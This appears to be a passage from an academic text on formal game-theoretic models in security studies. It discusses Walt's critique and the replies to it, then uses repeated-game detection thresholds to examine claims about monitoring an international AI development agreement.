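Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, attacks formal models in security studies more broadly. Walt treats an equilibrium as a prediction that researchers should test against evidence, and complains that much of the recent work had not been carefully tested. When a model has several equilibria, as repeated games usually do, logic alone cannot show which one will occur. Walt also cites experiments in which people did not revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. Governments that made the same mistake might overreact to an alarm. In an earlier example, a suspicious finding should have raised the estimated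 chance of cheating from 5% to 28%, but a frightened government might treat it as proof.

In a reply titled *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, Powell compares formal models to accounting standards. Good accounts let outsiders see how a company reached its figures, and a formal model lets them see which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Powell agrees with Walt that the ultimate goal is to explain real events. In another reply, Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow call logical consistency necessary but not sufficient for understanding international politics.

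Walt's criticism is convincing against anyone who expects states to comply at 24% detection and cheat at 22%. It is weaker against using thresholds in design, where they are mainly used to check whether a requirement follows from the stated assumptions. In *Economics*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) describe a similar role for economic theory, which can expose weaknesses in arguments as well as make predictions.

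Someone who says an AI agreement is worthless for deterrence unless inspectors can catch at least 90% of violations is assuming a temptation ratio of about 8 in the basic repeated game with δ = 0.9, or 9 if a violator makes a single all-or-nothing attempt. They must believe that a government would gain eight or nine times as much from a successful secret advance as it would lose from a return to racing. The opposite claim, that deterrence needs no monitoring, implies that a secret advance is worth no more than mutual restraint. Either belief could be true of a particular government, but critics of either claim would know which assumption to challenge.
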